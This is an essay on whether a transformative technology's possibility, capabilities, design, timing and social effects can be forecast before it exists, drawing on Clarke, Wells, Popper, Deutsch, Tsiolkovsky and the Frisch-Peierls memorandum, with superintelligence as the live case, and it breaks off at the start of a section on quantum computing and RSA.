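# Can we forecast the properties of a transformative technology before it exists?

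## What is being forecast, and what would count as success

Technological forecasting is the attempt to say something true about a technology before anyone has built it. It matters most for transformative technologies, which change how a whole society lives and works, as farming, steam power and electricity did. How much a forecaster can say varies greatly between inventions. A physicist in 1900 could have said a good deal about spaceflight. Newton's laws give the speed a rocket needs to orbit just above the atmosphere. It is the square root of *gR*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface and *R* is the Earth's radius, or about 8 kilometres per second. The same physicist could have said nothing about the laser, because nobody in 1900 had the concepts needed to state the idea. A laser depends on stimulated emission, in which light of the right frequency makes an excited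 atom give off more light identical to it. Einstein predicted this effect in 1916, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned this contrast into an exercise in a 1962 chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). He wrote that would-be prophets should imagine themselves in 1900 and ask which of today's machines would baffle the best scientists of that time. He thought that Archimedes or Leonardo would soon understand a helicopter or a diesel engine, but never a television set or a nuclear reactor. Complexity had little to do with it, since an early atomic bomb was in principle two lumps of metal brought together. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, calls this the "perplex the ancient" test and notes that Clarke applied it by judgement, without data. Kelly suspects that people foresee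 an invention when they can already picture something like it, and miss the ones that run on invisible forces. However, the test only sorts inventions by whether an earlier mind could have understood them, and someone may understand a machine without knowing when it will come or what it will do to the world.

### Five kinds of forecast

A forecaster may make claims about whether a technology is possible, what it will be able to do, how people will build it, when it will come, or how it will affect society. These claims rest on different evidence, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the rest. In 1945, Clarke made all five kinds of claim about the communications satellite.

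In *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), a letter to the British radio magazine Wireless World, Clarke pointed out that a satellite at the correct distance would circle the Earth once every 24 hours and so stay above the same spot. His full paper, which Wireless World (1945) printed that October, put the radius of this orbit at 42,000 kilometres. He was right that such an orbit is possible, and later inventions could not have made him wrong, because gravity determines which orbits are possible. His argument that radio signals could pass through the upper atmosphere was weaker, because nobody had yet sent one into space and he had to rely on indirect evidence.

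He was also broadly right about what the satellites could do. Three of them, spaced evenly around the orbit, could relay television to the whole planet. He calculated that a station would need only about 1.2 kilowatts to broadcast to the hemisphere beneath it, at a time when the London television service used about 3 kilowatts to cover a radius of less than fifty miles. This followed from geometry and the known behaviour of radio waves.

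Clarke got the design wrong. He pictured a space station with laboratories, living quarters and a crew relieved and supplied by a regular rocket service. The first commercial satellite in that orbit, Intelsat I or "Early Bird", was small and uncrewed. He was writing two years before the invention of the transistor, which made unattended electronics practical.

Clarke's dates were too late for one technology and too early for another. In the letter, he placed the 24-hour satellite "perhaps half a century ahead", but Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke* gives the launch of Early Bird as 6 April 1965, only twenty years later. In October, he thought atomic-powered rockets were unlikely to take as long as twenty years, but chemical rockets carried Early Bird and still carry everything that reaches orbit. As for the effects, he concluded that long-distance relay chains on the ground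 were hardly worth much further effort. Countries kept building them, and seabed cables now carry most of the traffic between continents.

Working on a technology gives little protection against such errors. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. He recalled this in a 1908 speech, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, and said he had avoided all predictions since. But Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future* reports that he declared in March 1909 that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. He was right about the motors of 1909, but Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927 in under 34 hours, with a better motor and a much faster aeroplane.

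The brothers' forecast about society failed because they misjudged how governments would respond to the aeroplane, although they understood what it could do. Orville recalled in 1917 that they had expected it to make war practically impossible, because governments would see that surprise attacks could no longer win. Aircraft did remove much of the surprise in the First World War. Orville wrote that each side knew what the other was doing, and he expected the deadlock to continue for years.

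Forecasters can sometimes foresee a technology's social effects. Clarke held that anyone could imagine a horseless carriage, but that the car parks and drive-through services that came with it were hard to predict. Yet Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, described motor trucks run by large carrier companies, private cars that could travel three hundred miles in a day, and wide roads reserved for motor traffic, with separated directions of travel and bridges at junctions. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports Paul Crabtree's count that about 80 percent of the book's dozens of predictions were at least partly right, which is a generous standard. Wells also dismissed the submarine, although Inverse's *When Submarines Were "Death Traps"* notes that the United States Navy was already paying for experiments. When he made his successful predictions about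 roads, he could already observe motor vehicles, though they were noisy and unreliable. His success is good evidence that a careful observer can foresee the effects of a technology that exists in crude form, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do so before the technology exists.

### Superintelligence as the live case

Superintelligent AI is the transformative technology that people are now trying hardest to foresee. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people, or large organisations, at almost all intellectual work. A program that beats everyone at Go is neither, because it is skilled in only one domain.

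Definitions of AGI differ. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), puts it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because without a fixed date the human standard would keep rising as people's tools improved, and people might even meet it by building a superintelligence first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), instead defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

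Today's leading systems grew out of language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Researchers call the model's average error its loss, and training reduces this loss over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks whose results they can score. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in this process. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so even the developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

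A forecast of when AI will arrive could refer to several different dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. The gap may be much shorter for software, which needs no new wiring; ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

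### Conditions and probabilities

A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens first. "A rocket that reaches 8 kilometres per second parallel to the ground will go into orbit" was as true in 1900 as it is now. "A rocket will go into orbit by 1960" is unconditional, so it also depends on budgets, wars and engineers. Wells openly made his reasoning conditional. He assumed that inventors would soon produce a light, quiet and powerful engine, and worked out what trucks and roads would follow.

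Forecasts about AI are often conditional. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, compares his approach to watching a pan of water that shows no sign of bubbling. The temperature has risen from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and if it reaches 212 the water will boil. The analogy makes the method look more reliable than it is, because the boiling point of water is known, while AI forecasters have to estimate the threshold as well as the rise. Sarma and colleagues favour conditional forecasts because an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether any particular decision would change that chance. The drawback is that a conditional forecast can't be shown to be wrong if its condition is never met.

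Forecasts can also be flat statements or probabilities. Wilbur Wright's remark about Paris was a flat statement, and one flight refuted it. In 2021, Karnofsky instead gave probabilities for the arrival of AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress: more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. No single outcome can refute these probabilities, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen.

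Judging a forecaster who states probabilities requires many forecasts. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent probability will happen. The Brier score is a common way to grade both calibration and boldness. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who always says 50 percent avoids very bad scores but demonstrates no knowledge. Success means beating such uninformed guesses over a long series of forecasts, and the arrival of AGI does not provide one. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts have no track record on this question, and Karnofsky conceded the same about himself.

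Even a well-calibrated forecaster needs a clear question, because a date means little unless we know exactly what it is for. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so technology alone can't easily explain the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, which the labour question includes, and partly to framing. Karnofsky saw a similar gap in an earlier survey and concluded that the respondents were not thinking very hard.

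### Speed and continuity

People who argue about the future of AI often confuse the speed of progress, which is how much changes in a year, with its continuity, which is whether the change follows from what came just before. A discontinuity is a sudden advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. One can measure its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once.

AI is an example of how fast a smooth process can be. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fourfold a year for more than a decade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares this with the slower peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2 times a year), solar installation (1.5 times) and human genome sequencing (3.3 times). Genewein and colleagues also estimate the growth of "effective compute", which includes improvements in method.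 They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to 10 times a year. Each factor is uncertain, and the product is more so. If the rate held for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Spread evenly, tenfold growth a year is about 21 percent a month or less than 1 percent a day, and it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

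Slow progress can be discontinuous. If a technology's performance improves by 1 percent a year and then doubles overnight, it has made seventy years of progress at once. For a technology that improves tenfold a year, the same doubling is less than four months of ordinary progress, and an observer might not notice it.

Growth can even accelerate without a sudden jump. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up as the systems improve. If the first doubling took a year, the next six months, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit inside two years, but the curve would not jump at any point before then. Real systems meet limits well before that, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

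So progress without jumps can still be too fast for people to react to, and rapid progress doesn't prove that a jump is coming. Any claim about continuity also has to specify which quantity is meant. In Karnofsky's pan, for example, the water's temperature rises steadily but the bubbling starts quite abruptly.

### Three views, and what depends on them

There are three competing views on how much anyone can know about a technology in advance. The first is that nobody can foresee new knowledge, because anyone who could fully describe a discovery would already have made it. The second is that established theory can show what a technology could do long before anyone can build it, as it did for the rocket. The third is that forecasters can extend a measured trend into the future without knowing which inventions will sustain it.

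For most technologies the dispute matters little, because people can wait to see what the technology does and then respond. Cars were in use for decades before they had seat belts, and many people died because of the delay, but the problem could still be corrected. If a technology could do irreversible harm, people have to start preparing before it exists, using whatever forecast is available. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on its probability.

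What people can prepare depends on the kind of forecast they have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its safety plan on a forecast about design, namely that AGI will be built with current methods. If progress with those methods stalls, the plan becomes somewhat less relevant, but the danger also decreases. If different methods replace them, many of the plan's measures will no longer fit, and the paper accepts that its approach would need to be rethought from the ground up.

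## The view that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can foresee new knowledge, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He wasn't writing about technology. He wanted to refute historicism, his name for the belief that history obeys laws from which we can foretell its later stages, as Marx foretold the fall of capitalism. naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, gives the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

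1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can yield predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would soon outgrow the food supply and that mass starvation was inevitable. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

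Popper ruled out historical predictions only so far as new knowledge might affect the outcome, and he accepted that an economist can predict what will follow under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why he thought historians could not follow the example of astronomers, who predict eclipses unconditionally. Astronomers combine physical laws with a description of the solar system, and this works over long periods because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Modern society has none of these properties. Popper also warned against mistaking a trend for a law. A law holds everywhere, but a trend describes what has happened under particular conditions and may stop when they change.

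This offers little reassurance to someone forecasting a technology, because new knowledge makes up most of what is new in an invention, while it is only one influence on a war or an election.

### Can a predictor foresee its own results?

Popper thought the second step almost self-evident. He wrote that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it worked, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this argument was not a proof, but said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge either.

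Suppose, for example, that a team plans to compute a digit of pi tomorrow, beyond those already known. The team can't say today what the digit will be. It could run the program today, but then it would be making the discovery today rather than predicting it.

Popper published more complicated attempts at a formal proof in 1950. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, identify three. Two depend on limits on the information a machine can have about itself. To predict its own behavior, it would have to describe its own act of describing and store enough information about itself to work out what it will do. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper argued that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency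 of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that prints an error message whenever someone asks it a mathematical question, which would make its response predictable.

They prefer a case with two machines. The first must print 0 or 1 as its forecast of what the second will do. The second reads the forecast and does the opposite. Every forecast the first machine can print is therefore false, however fast it computes and however well it models the second. If *P* is the prediction, the machine has to solve *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. Neither machine behaves randomly, and an outside observer who kept quiet could predict both perfectly. Marx's forecast of revolution may have failed for a similar reason. McDonough suggests that capitalists read his account of their system's weaknesses and changed their practices in time to prevent the revolution.

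Philosophers disagree about what the paradox of predictability proves. Takács concludes that an all-knowing predictor cannot exist even in the abstract. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict an act while also intending to falsify the prediction.

The most general result is the physicist David Wolpert's proof, in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), that no device inside a universe can predict everything about that universe without error, whatever its laws of physics. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) describes Wolpert's work as a formal development of Popper's "physical predicting machines". For example, no machine can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Yes would be wrong because the machine did not answer no,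 and no would be wrong because it did. The short proof in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* uses the same fact, that a computer's prediction cannot be the opposite of itself. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the limit remains even if the universe has finitely many possible states, though a second device may be able to answer the question that the first cannot.

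These theorems show that every predictor will fail on some question. They don't establish that "Will chemists make a room-temperature superconductor by 2040?" is one of those questions, and it doesn't appear to be, because its answer isn't constructed to contradict the forecast. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's later book on the subject for the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. That doesn't imply that a calculator can predict nothing about what it will learn. The simpler point about the digit of pi matters more for technological forecasting than the formal proofs do.

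### The wheel and the atom

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the simpler point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and in the case of the wheel, saying that is enough to invent it.

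The wheel suits the argument unusually well because a good description of a wheel nearly tells you how to make one. But people described "a machine that carries people through the air" for centuries before anyone invented the aeroplane. MacIntyre limited his argument to radical conceptual innovation, in which the idea itself is new, so it applies much better to the laser than to the aeroplane.

In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) reaches a similar position but does not claim that logic alone proves it. He expects much of future knowledge to be inscrutable to us because we lack many of the questions as well as the answers. Newton could not have asked most of the questions that occupied quantum physicists, because he lacked the concepts needed to state them.

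The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, developed Popper's argument into a general rule in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to change while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, he gave the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast the world's energy supply. The forecast would leave out nuclear energy, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power. Even a forecaster who somehow learned that nuclear power was coming would go wrong. He might conclude that fossil fuels would fade by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build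 up, because he could not foresee the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

Deutsch applies the rule to himself. When Walker reminded him of a passage in his book about people overcoming death from ageing within a few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had said it would happen by then, he had prophesied and was wrong. He was willing to defend the more modest claim that nothing in known biology or physics sets a fixed limit on the human lifespan.

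His choice of 1900 helps his case a good deal. In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat that radium gives off, which made it clear that atoms held far more energy than any fuel. H. G. Wells read the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular books on the subject, and in the 1914 novel *The World Set Free* he described both atomic power and cities destroyed by atomic bombs. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission only in December 1938. So for about thirty-five years people could say that the energy was there and guess that somebody would release it, although nobody knew how. It remained a guess, and in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, called the idea moonshine.

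### Is the premise true only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper derives his second step from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

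Popper's defenders can point to the many past discoveries that nobody expected. Mises Wire accepts this and considers more of them likely. But this defence replaces a claim of logical impossibility, which would apply equally in every field, with a generalisation from history, which can hold better in one field than in another. It might be a very good guide to fundamental physics and a poor one to battery design, where engineers often improve a known device by known methods. The first step of Popper's argument is also a generalisation, since it assumes that knowledge will keep shaping history as it has so far.

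Mises Wire also questions the move from the second step to the third. Even if nobody can know everything important about the future, somebody may know part of it. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse had made a related criticism in Partisan Review (1959), arguing that knowledge changes history only when a society accepts it, which depends on needs and capabilities that an observer can already see. In the first century, for example, Hero of Alexandria described a ball spun by steam, but no industrial revolution followed. Marcuse's point is much more useful for judging which discoveries people will adopt than which they will make, because people can need something, such as a cure for cancer, for centuries without discovering it.

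### What can be known before the discovery

The team computing a digit of pi can't name the digit in advance, but it knows that it will have an answer by tomorrow evening, that the answer will be one of ten digits, and that any other team with a correct program will get the same one. Each of these predictions has a counterpart in real research.

People can sometimes foresee that a problem will be solved. In 1990, geneticists set out to read the whole human genome within fifteen years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They could not have written down the sequence in advance, but they could forecast the date because they already had a method that worked, and most of what remained was to make it faster and cheaper. When the United States expanded its cancer research in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. Nobody had a method for that,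 so the hope depended on ideas that might never come. Popper's argument explains well why that hope failed, but it has little bearing on the genome forecast.

People can also know a limit that every solution must obey. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that temperature alone determines the maximum efficiency of an engine that runs on heat. In its modern form, the limit is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and *T*c the temperature at which it gives off heat, both measured from absolute zero. A nuclear power station that raises steam at 300 degrees Celsius and cools it at 30 can therefore turn at most 47 percent of the heat into work. The limit applies even though Carnot knew nothing of nuclear power. Popper could hardly object to this example, because his own view of scientific laws was similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he regarded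 them as prohibitions, so that the conservation of energy amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. He would only have added that the law might turn out to be false.

Foreseeing what other people will discover is easiest for someone who has already discovered it. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate in secret without first sharing a key. Academic researchers in the United States published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal its own work to the public until 1997. In 1975, someone at GCHQ could have described in detail what the academics were about to find. This is consistent with the view that new knowledge cannot be foreseen, because the forecaster would already have had the knowledge. It is harder to foresee a discovery that nobody has made yet but several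 people are close to making.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, reported in 1961 on 264 multiple discoveries that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and two had nine. Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appeared solitary only because rivals gave up after reading that someone else had got there first.

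People often make the same discovery independently. This would be very rare if every discovery depended on one person's unrepeatable insight, so it suggests that existing knowledge had made some discoveries likely. An observer who understood that knowledge might have predicted what kind of discovery was coming without knowing its content.

The usual objection to lists of simultaneous discoveries is that they count loosely similar finds as the same. Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier share the credit for oxygen, but Priestley thought he had made air that lacked phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire, and only Lavoisier recognised it as an element. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen scientists who arrived at the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. He found that they had mostly said different things, which later readers merged into one law. The discoveries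 were more alike in the case of Neptune. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and calculated where it was. In 1846, Johann Galle found it within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that a particular theory was bound to appear in a particular form. It is less of a problem for forecasts of the general kind of invention to come. A prediction that an inventor will soon build a practical steamboat can be right even if two inventors would build different ones. A bigger problem with the evidence is that Ogburn, Thomas and Merton all worked backwards from successes. Their lists leave out discoveries that seemed equally close but never came, so we can't use them to work out how often a forecaster who relied on such signs would have been right.

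### Putting probabilities on the unknown

A forecaster might try to avoid the argument by giving a discovery a 30 percent chance instead of saying that it will happen. Popper's argument concerns a predictor that gives definite results, and a rough estimate of what one will learn is not contradictory.

*The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. When Walker asked Deutsch about Ord, Deutsch answered that we should not use numbers like that to decide which dangers to work on. He accepts a probability if it comes from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they know the belt and its physics, but they have no such basis for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond. He thinks there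 is also no basis for calculating the probability of events that depend on future ideas, and that giving a number only makes a guess look like knowledge.

Deutsch's point is easiest to see when the forecaster can't list the possibilities. An unknown digit of pi has ten possible values, so it is sensible to give each a 10 percent chance. A forecaster in 1900 could have divided 100 percent among coal, oil, wind and water, leaving nothing for nuclear power. He could have reserved some probability for "something nobody has thought of", basing the amount on how often earlier lists had left out the eventual outcome. Deutsch would reject this too, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, and he follows Popper in holding that no such inference is valid.

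Deutsch's position seems too strong here. People can test whether past surprises are a guide to future ones by scoring many forecasts about research against what happened. If the forecasters score well, their forecasts contain information, even if nobody can give the kind of explanation Deutsch wants. His doubts are much harder to answer for a single unprecedented event, such as the arrival of superintelligence.

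The line between prediction and prophecy is also less sharp in practice than in principle. Deutsch told Walker that he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that foretold the collapse of the Soviet state, which broke up in 1991. The book made a dated claim about a whole society, which is what Popper had ruled out. Deutsch accepted it because he thought the book explained well why the system could not last, but other forecasters will say that they have good explanations too.

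### The case against AI scenarios

Followers of Deutsch now use his rule to argue against forecasts of superintelligence. One of them, the podcaster Brett Hall, has made a long series of videos criticising AI 2027, a scenario that describes how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. These critics argue that a story about machines taking over scientific research is a story about the growth of knowledge, and therefore a prophecy, even if graphs support it. They think the objection still applies if the dates are presented as uncertain, because the scenario still assumes that superintelligence is coming. They also argue that a true AGI would have to create new explanations, as people do, and that nobody can program this ability because nobody understands how it works. In their view, making language models larger will not provide that understanding.

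The objection is strongest against detailed forecasts. If a scenario names the new training method that researchers will adopt in a given month, either the method already exists or the writers made it up. The objection is weaker against the general claim that AI will become able to do research, because people can have evidence that a problem will be solved before they have the solution, as the geneticists did in 1990. Whether AI developers are more like those geneticists or the cancer campaigners of 1971 depends on how much known methods can achieve, which logic can't settle.

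The prediction that larger models will never become AGI is itself a forecast about what research will find. If nobody can know today what AI researchers will discover next year, then Hall's side can't know that they won't reach AGI with larger models, or that a breakthrough in philosophy has to come first.

The argument from ignorance about creativity also assumes that people must understand an ability before they can produce it. MacIntyre's inventor does understand the wheel, because describing it is the same act as inventing it. But AI developers often can't explain how a trained model does what it does, and evolution produced human creativity without any theory of it. Training may still fail where evolution succeeded, but we would need experiments to find out.

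Popper's claim covers machines as well as people, so it would apply to a superintelligence. Even if such a system could solve in a week what would take people a century, it could not state at the start of the week what it would know only at the end. Human writers are in a worse position than the system itself to describe its discoveries in advance.

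## The view that theory shows what is possible before anyone can build it

Popper's argument concerns knowledge that nobody has yet, but some facts about an unbuilt machine can be calculated from what people already know. Theorists have used established physics and mathematics to work out what rockets, nuclear weapons and quantum computers could do, years or decades before engineers could build them. Some of these calculations held up much better than others.

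### The rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was a Russian schoolteacher who never built a rocket. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), he worked out how fast one could go. A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m* at speed *v*e, its own speed rises by *v*e × d*m*/*m*, because the total momentum can't change. A kilogram of gas therefore adds more speed late in the flight, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation:

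Δ*v* = *v*e × ln(*m*0/*m*1)

Here Δ*v* is the total gain in speed, *m*0 is the rocket's mass with full tanks, *m*1 is its mass with empty tanks, and ln is the natural logarithm.

To reach a low orbit, a rocket needs a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres per second. Nearly 8 of this is the orbital speed, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance during the climb. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, so the rocket must be e^(9.4/3), or about 23, times heavier fuelled than empty. Liquid hydrogen gives about 4.4 kilometres per second, which reduces the ratio to about 8.5. The tanks, engines and cargo can therefore make up about 4 percent of the launch weight with kerosene and 12 percent with hydrogen. Gunpowder gives at most 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to about 12,000, so a gunpowder rocket could not reach orbit however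 large it was.

The equation contains nothing about how the engine works, so no later invention could make it out of date. Tsiolkovsky also learned from it what to look for in a fuel. He proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen in an article he wrote in 1898, the year James Dewar first liquefied hydrogen. American engineers first flew a hydrogen-fuelled rocket successfully in 1963.

The equation left most of the engineering questions unanswered. Tsiolkovsky could not say how to keep a combustion chamber from melting, or whether anyone could build a rocket whose structure and cargo together weighed only 4 percent of the total. Engineers largely avoided the weight problem by dropping empty tanks on the way up. If two stages each supply half of the 9.4 kilometres per second, each needs a full-to-empty weight ratio of only 4.8, with the upper stage included in the lower stage's empty weight.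 Tsiolkovsky described such "rocket trains" in 1929, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. His article contributed little to this. According to the introduction to its English translation, it had minimal influence on rocket research abroad, and Robert Goddard repeated much of the work in the United States seventeen years later.

The same physics can also give misleading results when it is applied to a poor design. In 1941, the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke later pointed out that Campbell's mathematics was faultless. But Campbell had assumed a wasteful route, and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up. He had shown only that this design would fail, and a single workable design would be enough to prove the trip possible. The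 Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969 weighed about 3,000 tonnes.

### From the chain reaction to the bomb

Rutherford had a good reason to dismiss atomic power as moonshine in a speech in September 1933. Physicists were splitting atoms with beams of protons, nearly all of which missed, so the beams used far more energy than the reactions released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so about 81 doublings would split them all. With fast neutrons, this would take less than a millionth of a second.

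Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't know of any element that would release more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. His forecast depended on such an element existing, and for five years nobody knew whether one did. Then Hahn and Strassmann found fission in uranium, and in early 1939 teams in Paris and New York showed that each fission releases more than one new neutron.

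Most physicists still thought a bomb impracticable, because natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, pointed out in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that earlier discussions had overlooked pure uranium-235. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest lump that can sustain a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. He had put no numbers into the formula, because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. In February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

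Frisch and Peierls calculated that a critical sphere of uranium-235 would have a radius of 2.1 centimetres and weigh about 600 grams. A bare critical sphere actually has a radius of about 8.5 centimetres and weighs about 50 kilograms. They had assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 nuclei about eight times more readily than they do, which made the radius four times too small. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this alone produced a 64-fold error, and using too low a density for uranium raised it to about 80-fold. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound.

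Frisch and Peierls predicted the effects much more accurately. They expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, with a blast that would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. They warned that the wind would spread radioactive material, and they thought the only real defence would be the threat of retaliation with a similar bomb. The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which less than one kilogram split, and released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. The memorandum did not mention plutonium, which chemists first made the following winter and which was used in the Nagasaki bomb.

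Underestimating the critical mass probably helped the project. A bomb that needed a kilogram of uranium-235 seemed worth a government's attention, and a British committee was soon studying the idea. By July 1941 the committee had raised the estimate to about 11 kilograms. An overestimate could have ended the work. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, telling fellow prisoners that a bomb would need about a tonne, although he corrected himself within days.

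### Quantum computers and encryption

The RSA system, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, uses a number *N* that is the product of two large primes. *N* can be public, but only someone who knows the primes can read the messages. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody has found a practical way to recover them from a 617-digit (2,048-bit) product with an ordinary computer.

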